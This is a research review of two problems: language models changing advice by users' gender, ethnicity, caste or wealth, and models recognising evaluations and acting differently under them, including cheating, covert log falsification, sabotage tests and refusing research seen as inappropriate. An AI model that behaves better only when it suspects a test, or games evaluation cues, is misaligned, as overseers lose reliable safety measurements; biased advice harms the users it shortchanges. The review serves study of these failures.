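Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's writing. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a public dataset that records each person's demographic traits. They added a new question to the end of each conversation and gave the whole text to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions asked whether a symptom needed medical attention, what the user's legal rights were, whether the user qualified for a government benefit, whether a politically charged factual claim was true, and what starting salary the user should expect. Each question had a yes/no or single-number answer that should not have depended on who was asking.

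The team called a question sensitive to a trait if the answers differed between groups at the 5% significance level. In some applications, more than half the questions were sensitive to the user's gender or ethnicity, whereas chance would produce about one in twenty. The differences were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For the yes/no questions, the average effects of gender and ethnicity were mostly within about 0.1 in log-odds, or at most 2.5 percentage points. With thousands of conversations for each question, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

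No group fared worse in every area. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, but they also more often advised most non-White groups to seek medical attention. They recommended lower salaries to older users and encouraged them less often to see a doctor. The models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits, even though eligibility did not depend on gender. On factual political questions, they gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users and more conservative ones to Black and older users.

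The experiment is only partly a matched test, because the preceding conversation changes with the user. People from different groups may have chosen different topics, and some may have stated their identity. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation and some other traits, but not for everything a person wrote. They also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the shift is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

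### Salary targets for men and women

Models from 2026 still give men and women different advice about pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 requests for help with a job negotiation. In the first 6,000, the candidates stated their gender, and men received salary targets $2,408 higher than women of the same age in the same job. In the other 80,000, only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. All four models in this larger test recommended higher salary targets to men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

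The models also ranked 25 items a candidate might negotiate for. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, with odds ratios of about 2.3, where 1 would mean no difference. Stock options and help with relocation ranked higher for men, with odds ratios of about 0.6. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly each item suggests a caregiver or a breadwinner. The models' rankings correlated strongly with these ratings in the stereotypical direction, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

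Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to an individual is discrimination even when the average is accurate, and the candidates had said nothing about their preferences or families. This is their reply to the defence that the models could be personalising their advice, since women may on average care more about flexible work. The defence is weaker still for the salary targets, because even a woman who welcomed a reminder about parental leave would hardly accept a lower target on account of her gender.

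### Flights and insurance for rich and poor

A user's wealth is a more plausible reason to change a recommendation than their gender. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, a study from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models act as personal shopping agents in 325,000 runs. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health-insurance plans or PhD programmes in computer science. Depending on the condition, it could look up the user's profile, read the user's e-mails or see nothing about the user.

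The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five traits, including wealth, employment and health. The team measured the gap as the average price of the options recommended to wealthy users minus the average for poor users who made the same request. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

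Recommended prices rose more for wealthy users than they fell for poor users. Averaged over models, wealthy users got flights $85 more expensive than those an uninformed agent recommended, while poor users got flights $51 cheaper. For insurance, wealthy users' recommendations were $172 more expensive and poor users' were $14 cheaper. Hiding the user's finances cut the flight gaps to about $20 or less. Hiding other details did not reliably narrow the gaps, and with employment hidden, Opus 4.8's insurance gap grew from $284 to $317 a month.

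A wealthy traveller may well want a better seat, so a gap of $198 doesn't by itself show that the agent served anyone badly. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore had the users ask for the cheapest flight. The gap then fell to $20 for Opus 4.8 and $21 for GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. These remaining gaps are clearly unwanted, because the users had asked for the lowest price. The models rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed the price against anything else. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

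### When the model guesses the user's finances

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, give financial advice to invented Indian users and estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after they followed it. The model had to imagine these figures, whereas the agent in the shopping experiment could read about the user's wealth. GPT-4o's estimates were 60.1% higher for men than for women with otherwise identical profiles before the advice, and 46.8% higher afterwards. The model more often steered women towards cautious saving and community support, and men towards investment and starting a business.

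Caste also changed the estimates. After the advice, total resources averaged about 280,000 rupees for users in the General category, 209,000 for Other Backward Classes, and 173,000 each for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The last three are official categories for disadvantaged groups.

Mahajan reports that the gender gap after advice shrank to 7.9% when the profile also named the user's district, but the size of this reduction is doubtful. The paper's averages for these profiles are about 75,800 rupees for men and 51,600 for women, a gap of 47%. If the 7.9% figure were right, it would suggest that GPT-4o relies on gender mainly when it has little other information. All these sums reflect GPT-4o's assumptions about the user, not money that anyone gained or lost.

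### Blame in personal disputes

In personal disputes, models tend to be harder on men. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which users describe their own bad behaviour and ask whether it was reasonable. In one, the user has diverted money meant to buy winter sugar for a couple's shared beehives. Ten models answered each scenario twice, once for a man and once for a woman, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten, scored the answers.

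In disputes between partners, the models put the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4, for example, did so in 90.2% of cases for men and 67.9% for women. The models also showed women more sympathy and offered more possible explanations for their behaviour. In public disputes, such as those between colleagues, the average gap in full blame was only 6 points.

Changing the user's gender in a dispute between partners also changes the partner's gender, because the man writes about a girlfriend and the woman about a boyfriend. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, putting each post in all four combinations of genders. Four other models then judged the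 posts.

Making the poster a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. Much of the apparent harshness towards men in GAMA-Bench may therefore be a response to the girlfriend's gender. This could also explain the smaller gap in public disputes, where Si and colleagues changed only the gender of the person at fault.

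The odds ratios make the effect on verdicts look larger than it was. Most posts received the same verdict in every version, and the verdict changed in 5.2% to 19.1% of comparisons. Some of these changes went against women, and some would have happened anyway, because the models sometimes give different verdicts on identical text. The net shift in women's favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Medical triage

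Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, is one of the most consequential uses of a model's advice. Hospitals have some reason to be interested, since *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled missing information and unfamiliar data better than conventional machine learning did in emergency-department triage.

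Omar and colleagues ran the largest matched test in this area, and the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports their results. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts and different social labels. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessment six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these differences, which clinical guidelines did not justify.

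Recommending too little care and recommending too much can cause different harms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, an evaluation of OpenAI's consumer health service, explains that too little urgency can delay life-saving treatment, while too much mainly increases the use of health services. By this standard, a poor patient who misses a necessary scan could be harmed more than a patient who sees a doctor sooner than necessary. But an unnecessary invasive procedure can still injure someone, and a needless psychiatric referral may distract from a physical illness.

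### Tests that found almost no shift

Small, informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 from August 2026 had different results. These models still hold stereotypes, which were easy to see when they invented fictional characters. In one story, a character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users named José and Wei asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

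The same happened with gender. A request signed by Emily got the same advice as one signed by Michael, but explicitly stating "I am a woman" changed the answer. In 40 responses about chest symptoms to users whose names suggested different genders and ethnicities, the models always told the user to take the symptoms seriously and get an evaluation.

To check whether the models had detected the cues, the tester created two users who never stated their class. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, and the other about double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both asked the same salary question. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When asked afterwards to guess their current incomes, it estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same pattern. The models could infer the users' class,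 but this had very little influence on their advice.

Leisure suggestions changed more. The models recommended more romance novels when the request for a book was cheerful, with an emoji and exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. Their travel advice emphasised safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife for those who seemed masculine. The models often guessed that the cheerful user was a woman, but an emoji also conveys a mood, so gender may not fully explain the difference.

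These results suggest that training has led recent models to ignore identity where using it would look like discrimination, and to use it where that would look like personalisation. If so, shifts should be smaller when more is at stake. But Born and colleagues found large salary gaps, which are hard to reconcile with this idea.

### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small difference. Gemini's two salary recommendations differ by $2,500, which is less than 2% of the salary but more than the $1,594 gap that Born and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B. They could establish a gap that small because they had 20,000 answers from each model.

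The number of answers a test needs depends on the size of the gap relative to the ordinary variation between answers. If *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, then an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level requires about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

answers in each group. In Born and colleagues' four models, *d* ranged from 0.14 to 0.56, so a test would need about 800 answers per group to find the smallest gap and 50 to find the largest. The 40 responses about chest symptoms come to at most seven per name on average. Even if none of seven answers dismisses the symptoms, the true rate of dismissal for that name could be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. The August tests therefore rule out gross differences in treatment but say little about modest ones.

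A model's response can also depend on whether users state a trait or only signal it through dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared these two cues by asking models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was White. The difference nearly disappeared when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English and did not mention race. The other model in the study, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused.

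Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety training that makes models react to explicit words for identity. Their own breakdown suggests a simpler cause for much of it. The biography itself seems to have confused Gemma, and the stated race seems to have made the confusion worse. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In the rest, it evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 attempts per condition, Gemma evaded the task 630 times with the Black biography, an average of 424 times with the White and Singaporean ones, and 95 times in standard English with no biography.

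Other studies found weaker effects when the model had to infer the trait. Priyanshu and colleagues report that the flight gap was on average about a third as large when the agent read the whole inbox as when it could look up the profile. For Opus 4.8, however, the gap was $248 after the agent read only two e-mails and $59 after it read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and when it could open only two e-mails, it opened the two financial ones first in 97% of runs. A prominent hint may therefore matter as much as a formal statement. The names in Born and colleagues' larger test came with pronouns, which are a stronger cue than a signature at the end of a message.

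The most convincing explanation is how much the request leaves open. In the shopping experiment, the gaps were much smaller in most cases once the user set a price limit, even though the agents and their information about the user stayed the same. Born and colleagues deliberately gave few details about the candidates in their open-ended requests, and Mahajan's users gave no financial figures, so the model had to fill in what was missing, and the user's identity was one of the few clues. Wang and Song's results with famous names in short texts fit the same pattern.

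How open-ended a question is doesn't fully explain how much the answer changes with the user. Exam questions have one right answer, and Claude 3 Opus could usually give it, yet it did much worse for less educated Iranians. Some of its refusals said that the subject lay outside the user's life experience, so part of the problem was that it withheld answers it treated as unsuitable for the user. The salary question in the August tests was open-ended, yet the answer hardly changed.

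Newer or more capable models are not consistently more even-handed. Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest model in Born and colleagues' larger test, had the smallest salary gap. GPT-5.5 had a smaller flight gap than GPT-5, but Opus 4.8 had the largest of any model. Within the Qwen3 family, Si and colleagues found that larger models tended to show larger gender gaps, and that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce them. A model can also have relevant information without acting on it, as when GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances and mostly ignored them.

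### Whether shifts grow with the stakes

Few studies vary the stakes while keeping the cue the same. The shopping experiment comes closest, because the same users made three kinds of purchase. Prices differ too much across the three to compare the dollar gaps directly, so the table shows each gap as a fraction of the difference between the cheapest and most expensive options on the list, calculated from Priyanshu and colleagues' figures.

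| Model | Flights | Health insurance | PhD programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 10% | 1% |

The relative gap is by far the smallest for PhD programmes, even though a PhD takes years and a flight takes hours. The comparison is rough, since people choose a doctorate for many reasons other than price and an extremely expensive option can widen the range. Still, it provides no evidence that these models adapt more to wealth when the decision is more important.

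Si and colleagues divided their scenarios into three levels of severity and found that the gender gap tended to shrink as the misconduct became worse, though it never disappeared. This may again be because the model has less freedom in its answer. If it puts the full blame on nearly everyone for a serious offence, its judgements of men and women can't differ much. In the August tests, shifts were also smaller in salary and medical advice than in book recommendations.

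The evidence so far therefore leans against the idea that shifts grow as the stakes rise, though their consequences still can. Opus 4.8's insurance gap is slightly smaller than its flight gap as a share of the price range, but it comes to $3,408 a year, about 17 times the cost of the flight gap on a single trip.

### From changed advice to real harm

A simulated request shows that advice changes with the user, but harm also depends on what people do with the advice. Born and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed the salary advice. A woman given a target $5,000 too low might accept $1,000 less than she could have got, and later percentage raises would carry that loss forward for years. She would lose nothing if her employer paid everyone on a fixed scale. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart by running more prompts.

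The problem is more serious in medicine. Omar and colleagues could compare 32 versions of a patient because the clinical facts stayed the same, but invented versions have no health outcomes to measure. Their study can show unequal recommendations but not how many people would suffer from them. For that, researchers would need to follow real patients whose care depended on a model's advice and record how often a nurse or doctor overruled it.

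Simulations can also underestimate harm. Kearney and colleagues worded each question identically for everyone, but real users phrase their own questions and so give the model more clues about themselves. Priyanshu and colleagues tested only single requests, with no long conversation or memory in which information about the user could build up.

Real users also can't easily notice a shift. A job candidate sees only the advice she receives, while an employer can compare the offers it makes to men and women. Each recommendation may look reasonable on its own, so a harmful difference could last a long time without anyone complaining.

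## Whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested

The matched tests so far changed who was asking. A context can also suggest that the situation is a test with no real user. Before a company releases a model, its staff and outside testers try it in simulated situations to predict how it will behave with real users. If the model behaves more safely when a situation looks like a test, the results will make it seem safer than it is. Release decisions depend on these results, so researchers have studied signs that a situation is a test more than any other cue.

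Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report released with the model, omits the full results of scenarios meant to draw the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that the model often wrote that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real extreme situation.

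A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Evaluation awareness matters for safety only if it changes behaviour. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently, so researchers have to measure recognition, verbalisation and behaviour separately.

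### Recognising a test and mentioning it

Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked, but mentioned the possibility less often on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked each model after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

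A fall in verbalised awareness of being tested is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol verbalised this awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention fewer of them. Zhong and colleagues found something similar to the latter when newer models stopped mentioning famous users but still treated them differently.

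Asking a model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested may suggest a possibility that played no part in its original answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, instead studied activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, in six open-weight models. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores activations along one direction. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

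The probe may have detected something simpler than awareness, since benchmark questions and casual chats differ in form and subject. Still, the low correlation shows that verbalised awareness is a poor indicator of whatever distinction the models make internally.

Testers can't easily remove the cue by telling a model that the situation is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models often indicated that they were in an evaluation even when the system prompt described a real deployment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) attributes awareness more to how plausible the task is than to how realistic the scenario is. A detailed imitation of an office may therefore not help if few employees would make the request.

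### Adding and removing remarks about testing

If awareness changes behaviour through what a model writes in its reasoning, editing the reasoning should change the answer. In *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on eight open-weight models, using four sets of 500 items that covered harmful requests, scenarios that reward misaligned choices, moral dilemmas and political statements.

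In one experiment, researchers took reasoning that did not mention a test, inserted a sentence about being evaluated, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted an unrelated remark by the model about its own thinking at the same place. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning off just before it first mentioned a test and had the model generate new continuations until one did not mention a test.

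Inserting the sentence about a third of the way through had almost no effect. The largest shift on any of the four sets was a Cohen's ω of 0.06, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small. Removing remarks produced shifts of up to 0.12. Inserting the sentence at the start had a larger effect, making answers to political statements noncommittal 11.3 percentage points more often. Knecht and colleagues infer that models tend to settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

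Some shifts were larger than the averages suggest. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers on the political statements, while other models moved towards noncommittal ones. The models also rarely did anything harmful in these tests, which left little room for awareness to make them safer. Models may still recognise a test after their words about being tested are removed. After a cut, they often wrote about being tested again, and many attempts reached the limit of 20 tries.

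Aranguri and Bloom (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. They edited the reasoning of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, a set of adversarial requests, and found that awareness of being tested made the model refuse more often. Knecht and colleagues included Kimi K2.5 among their eight models, but its answers to their harmful requests barely changed, so the model alone can't explain the disagreement. The difference in requests may explain it, since Fortress prompts are more realistic and give more context, which could leave the model less certain whether to refuse.

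Aranguri and Bloom also compared answers without editing them. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, report that about 3% to 6% of the answers in that study came with verbalised awareness, and that these refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often than the rest. If *p* is the share of aware answers and *d* is the extra refusal among them, awareness inflates the overall refusal rate by

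*p* × *d*.

Even the highest values give only about 1.1 percentage points (0.06 × 18). The true figure may be lower, because requests that look like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway, or higher, because the calculation leaves out any awareness that the model did not mention.

Schoen and colleagues found the clearest effect on more serious behaviour in their study of covert actions, such as secretly falsifying a log. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains that covert actions became more common when awareness of being tested was removed from the model's reasoning, and rarer when it was inserted. A remark about being tested may have more time to affect behaviour in these tasks, because a model working through a series of files makes many choices after it first suspects a test, whereas a model can decide to refuse a request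 for a weapon as soon as it reads it.

### Changing activations instead of words

Researchers can also alter the activations linked to awareness of being tested, a technique called steering. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered several models and measured how often they carried out harmful tasks. When Qwen3 was steered away from awareness, its compliance on realistic tasks rose from 20.1% to 41.8%, as expected if awareness had made it more careful. QwQ, by contrast, complied more when steered towards awareness (56.3%, up from 36.2%) and less when steered away from it (28.8%). A model may be more willing to comply when it thinks a task is a harmless exercise.

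However, steering may change more than awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences about testing and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed these neurons at their usual level in the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped verbalising awareness of being tested, and it also refused less often.

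To check whether refusals had fallen because the model stopped mentioning a test, Feng and colleagues looked at questions on which it did not mention one either before or after the change. Fixing 30,000 of the neurons still lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the change while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which allowed them to divide the fall into parts. The loss of written remarks accounted for 4% to 10% of the fall, though possibly none of it. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution. Unverbalised awareness could account for at most the remaining 39% to 47%, which also includes any other internal changes.

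This helps explain why editing text usually has a small effect and steering a large one. Some of the apparent effect of steering comes from pushing the model directly towards or away from refusal. In QwQ, suppressing awareness made the model comply less in one study and more in the other. The tasks differed, but at least one of the interventions probably also changed something besides awareness.

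### What the model thinks the test is for

A model can recognise that it is being tested without identifying which behaviour will pass. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) separates remarks in a model's reasoning that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On Fortress, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning contained the first kind of remark than when it contained the second. Averaging over all remarks about testing would mix these opposite tendencies and could show an effect close to zero.

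Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a similar pattern at OpenAI. They studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and must decide how to respond. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not change the results significantly. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

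They also compared the evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The evaluations therefore made the models look less safe than they were. This comparison is weaker than a matched test because the real tasks were only similar to the simulated ones. The experiment with stated objectives doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a mistaken guess about what evaluators want can cause at least part of the gap.

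### Learning how evaluations are built

A model may also learn what evaluations look like from its training data, which includes papers and posts about AI testing. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge by training three models on about 106 million tokens (word pieces) of invented documents. The documents described seven common features of evaluations, including ethical dilemmas, placeholder text and unusually generous access to systems.

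Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, changed the most. Its rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8% on Agentic Misalignment, a set of simulated situations in which an AI agent can act against the organisation it works for. In a version of Nemotron trained on documents about a different test-related behaviour, the rate fell only to 27.3%. Qwen3's rate fell from 37.0% to 8.8%, but rose slightly, to 41.7%, when the model was trained on random web pages instead.

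Part of the gain remained in answers without verbalised awareness. In these answers, Nemotron was still safer on five of six benchmarks, with refusals up by 8.9 points on average, and Qwen3 was safer on four, with refusals up by 9.1 points.

The results for GLM 4.7 Flash are much less convincing. Its harmful-action rate fell from 18.7% to 8.3% after training on the evaluation documents, but training on random web pages lowered the rate just as far, to 8.0%. The model also refused harmful agent tasks less often after training on the evaluation documents, at 43.4% compared with 50.0%.

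Deckenbach and colleagues did not measure how the models would behave outside a benchmark, so it is unclear whether the documents inflated the safety scores. If Nemotron had become equally careful everywhere, its better score would be accurate. It did show some sign of general caution, since it also refused harmless but suspicious-sounding requests more often, at 12.2% compared with 4.5%. Qwen3 showed no such increase. Giving the retrained models ordinary agent tasks, with the same opportunities for harm and none of the seven features, would help settle the question.

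### A model that marks its own awareness

A model can behave differently in apparent tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a trait so that researchers can study it. These models wrote Python type hints, which are optional labels for kinds of data, more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. The researchers resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, but the gap between test and real use was still 7.0% in a Nemotron model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

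Such a gap shows that the cue changes the model's behaviour on average, but not whether the model recognised a test when it gave any particular answer. Researchers need that information to measure how often a detector of hidden awareness is right, so Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to provide it.

The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models put the sign § in an answer whenever they think they are being evaluated. The model learned to do this but also discussed the behaviour at length in its reasoning. Further training on edited examples removed most of this discussion, and the model continued to use the sign. It does so most reliably when the system prompt identifies it as an X100.

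How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the model was told nothing about testing and in 94.3% when the system prompt described an evaluation. When the model was told that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every set of questions tested this way. Describing the situation as a deployment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model that is already in use.

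Without such a statement, the sign appears mostly in answers to exam-like questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. It was rare on most of the safety tests, even though the original Qwen model's reasoning had sometimes included remarks that a harmful request looked like a test. The organism is therefore a better model of recognising exams than of recognising safety tests, the most important case.

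Researchers can use the signs as known answers to calibrate a detector, for example to set the score threshold for awareness and estimate how many cases it would miss. Donnelly and colleagues tested linear probes and two methods that translate activations into words. They built all the detectors on the original model, so none had learned what the signs meant. The best version of each method had a median AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 across four sets of prompts. All three were close to chance on one of the sets.

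When a model doesn't mention being tested, none of these detectors is reliable enough to establish that it is unaware of the test. A better detector would still need to be checked on other models, because a model trained to reveal its awareness through a sign may represent that awareness differently from a model that never learned to reveal it.

### How awareness develops during training

The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its open model family, OLMo 3, from many points in training, so researchers can see when verbalised awareness appears. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave these versions the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, only about 1.2% of the reasoning mentioned a possible test.

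The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The model was probably copying much of this from the examples, which DeepSeek-R1 had written. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a test in 21% of its responses to a large sample of safety prompts. The rate dropped sharply after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Only 8% of the better answers in that data mentioned a test.

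Reinforcement learning raised the rate again, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress. Imitation is less likely to explain this rise, because the model learns from its own scored attempts. Feng and colleagues also found a clear rise after reinforcement learning, although preference training had made little difference in their tests.

The ability to tell tests from real use seems to develop earlier. Heidari and colleagues could already separate the two in the activations of the pretrained OLMo models. The separation became clearer with fine-tuning and changed little afterwards, even as the larger model remarked on testing more often. Reinforcement learning may therefore have affected what the model wrote more than its ability to recognise tests.

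Behaviour changed less consistently. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared refusals on the same Fortress questions with and without verbalised awareness of being tested, so that differences between questions would not distort the comparison. The gap in refusals seemed to widen during reinforcement learning, but it varied a great deal from one version to the next.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports a similar separation between reasoning and behaviour in its o3 model. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario. For example, a model deciding whether to give a review board false survey answers might wonder if a hidden evaluation will compare those answers with its private ones. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because a model can do it without deciding whether it is in a test. It may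 also be related to reward-seeking.

During reinforcement learning for capabilities, which included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the survey scenario, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Longer reasoning does not explain the growth in metagaming, because metagaming also grew in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

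Later training, including safety training, reduced metagaming much more in some scenarios than in others. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario about an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model in the log scenario had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

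### When the cue changes consequential behaviour

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while acting as research assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's commands. Tasks included generating training data and choosing a monitoring system, sometimes for research that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The assistant could sabotage the research by quietly doing the work badly.

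The team found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. An automatic grader flagged some cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview did often openly refuse to help with research they treated as inappropriate.

When the simulation contained ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly distinguish it from AISI's real use of Claude Code. The best model identified the simulation in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%.

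Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task itself need not invalidate a test, because the same task would also look suspicious in real use. This is reasonable if models are given such tasks in real use and are about as suspicious of them there as in the test. The argument is less reassuring about a model that sabotages only when it is very confident it won't be caught, which the team could not rule out.

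Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested affects some kinds of misbehaviour more than others. When Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card. Awareness of being tested seems to matter most when a model could plausibly either comply or refuse, or when it would otherwise break a rule fairly often. It has little effect when the answer is already settled, or when knowing about the test gives no hint of what the evaluators want.

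Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These percentages don't show whether awareness made the models look better or worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little information about the direction or size of the resulting changes in behaviour.

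One indication comes from a small test of Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a coding task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

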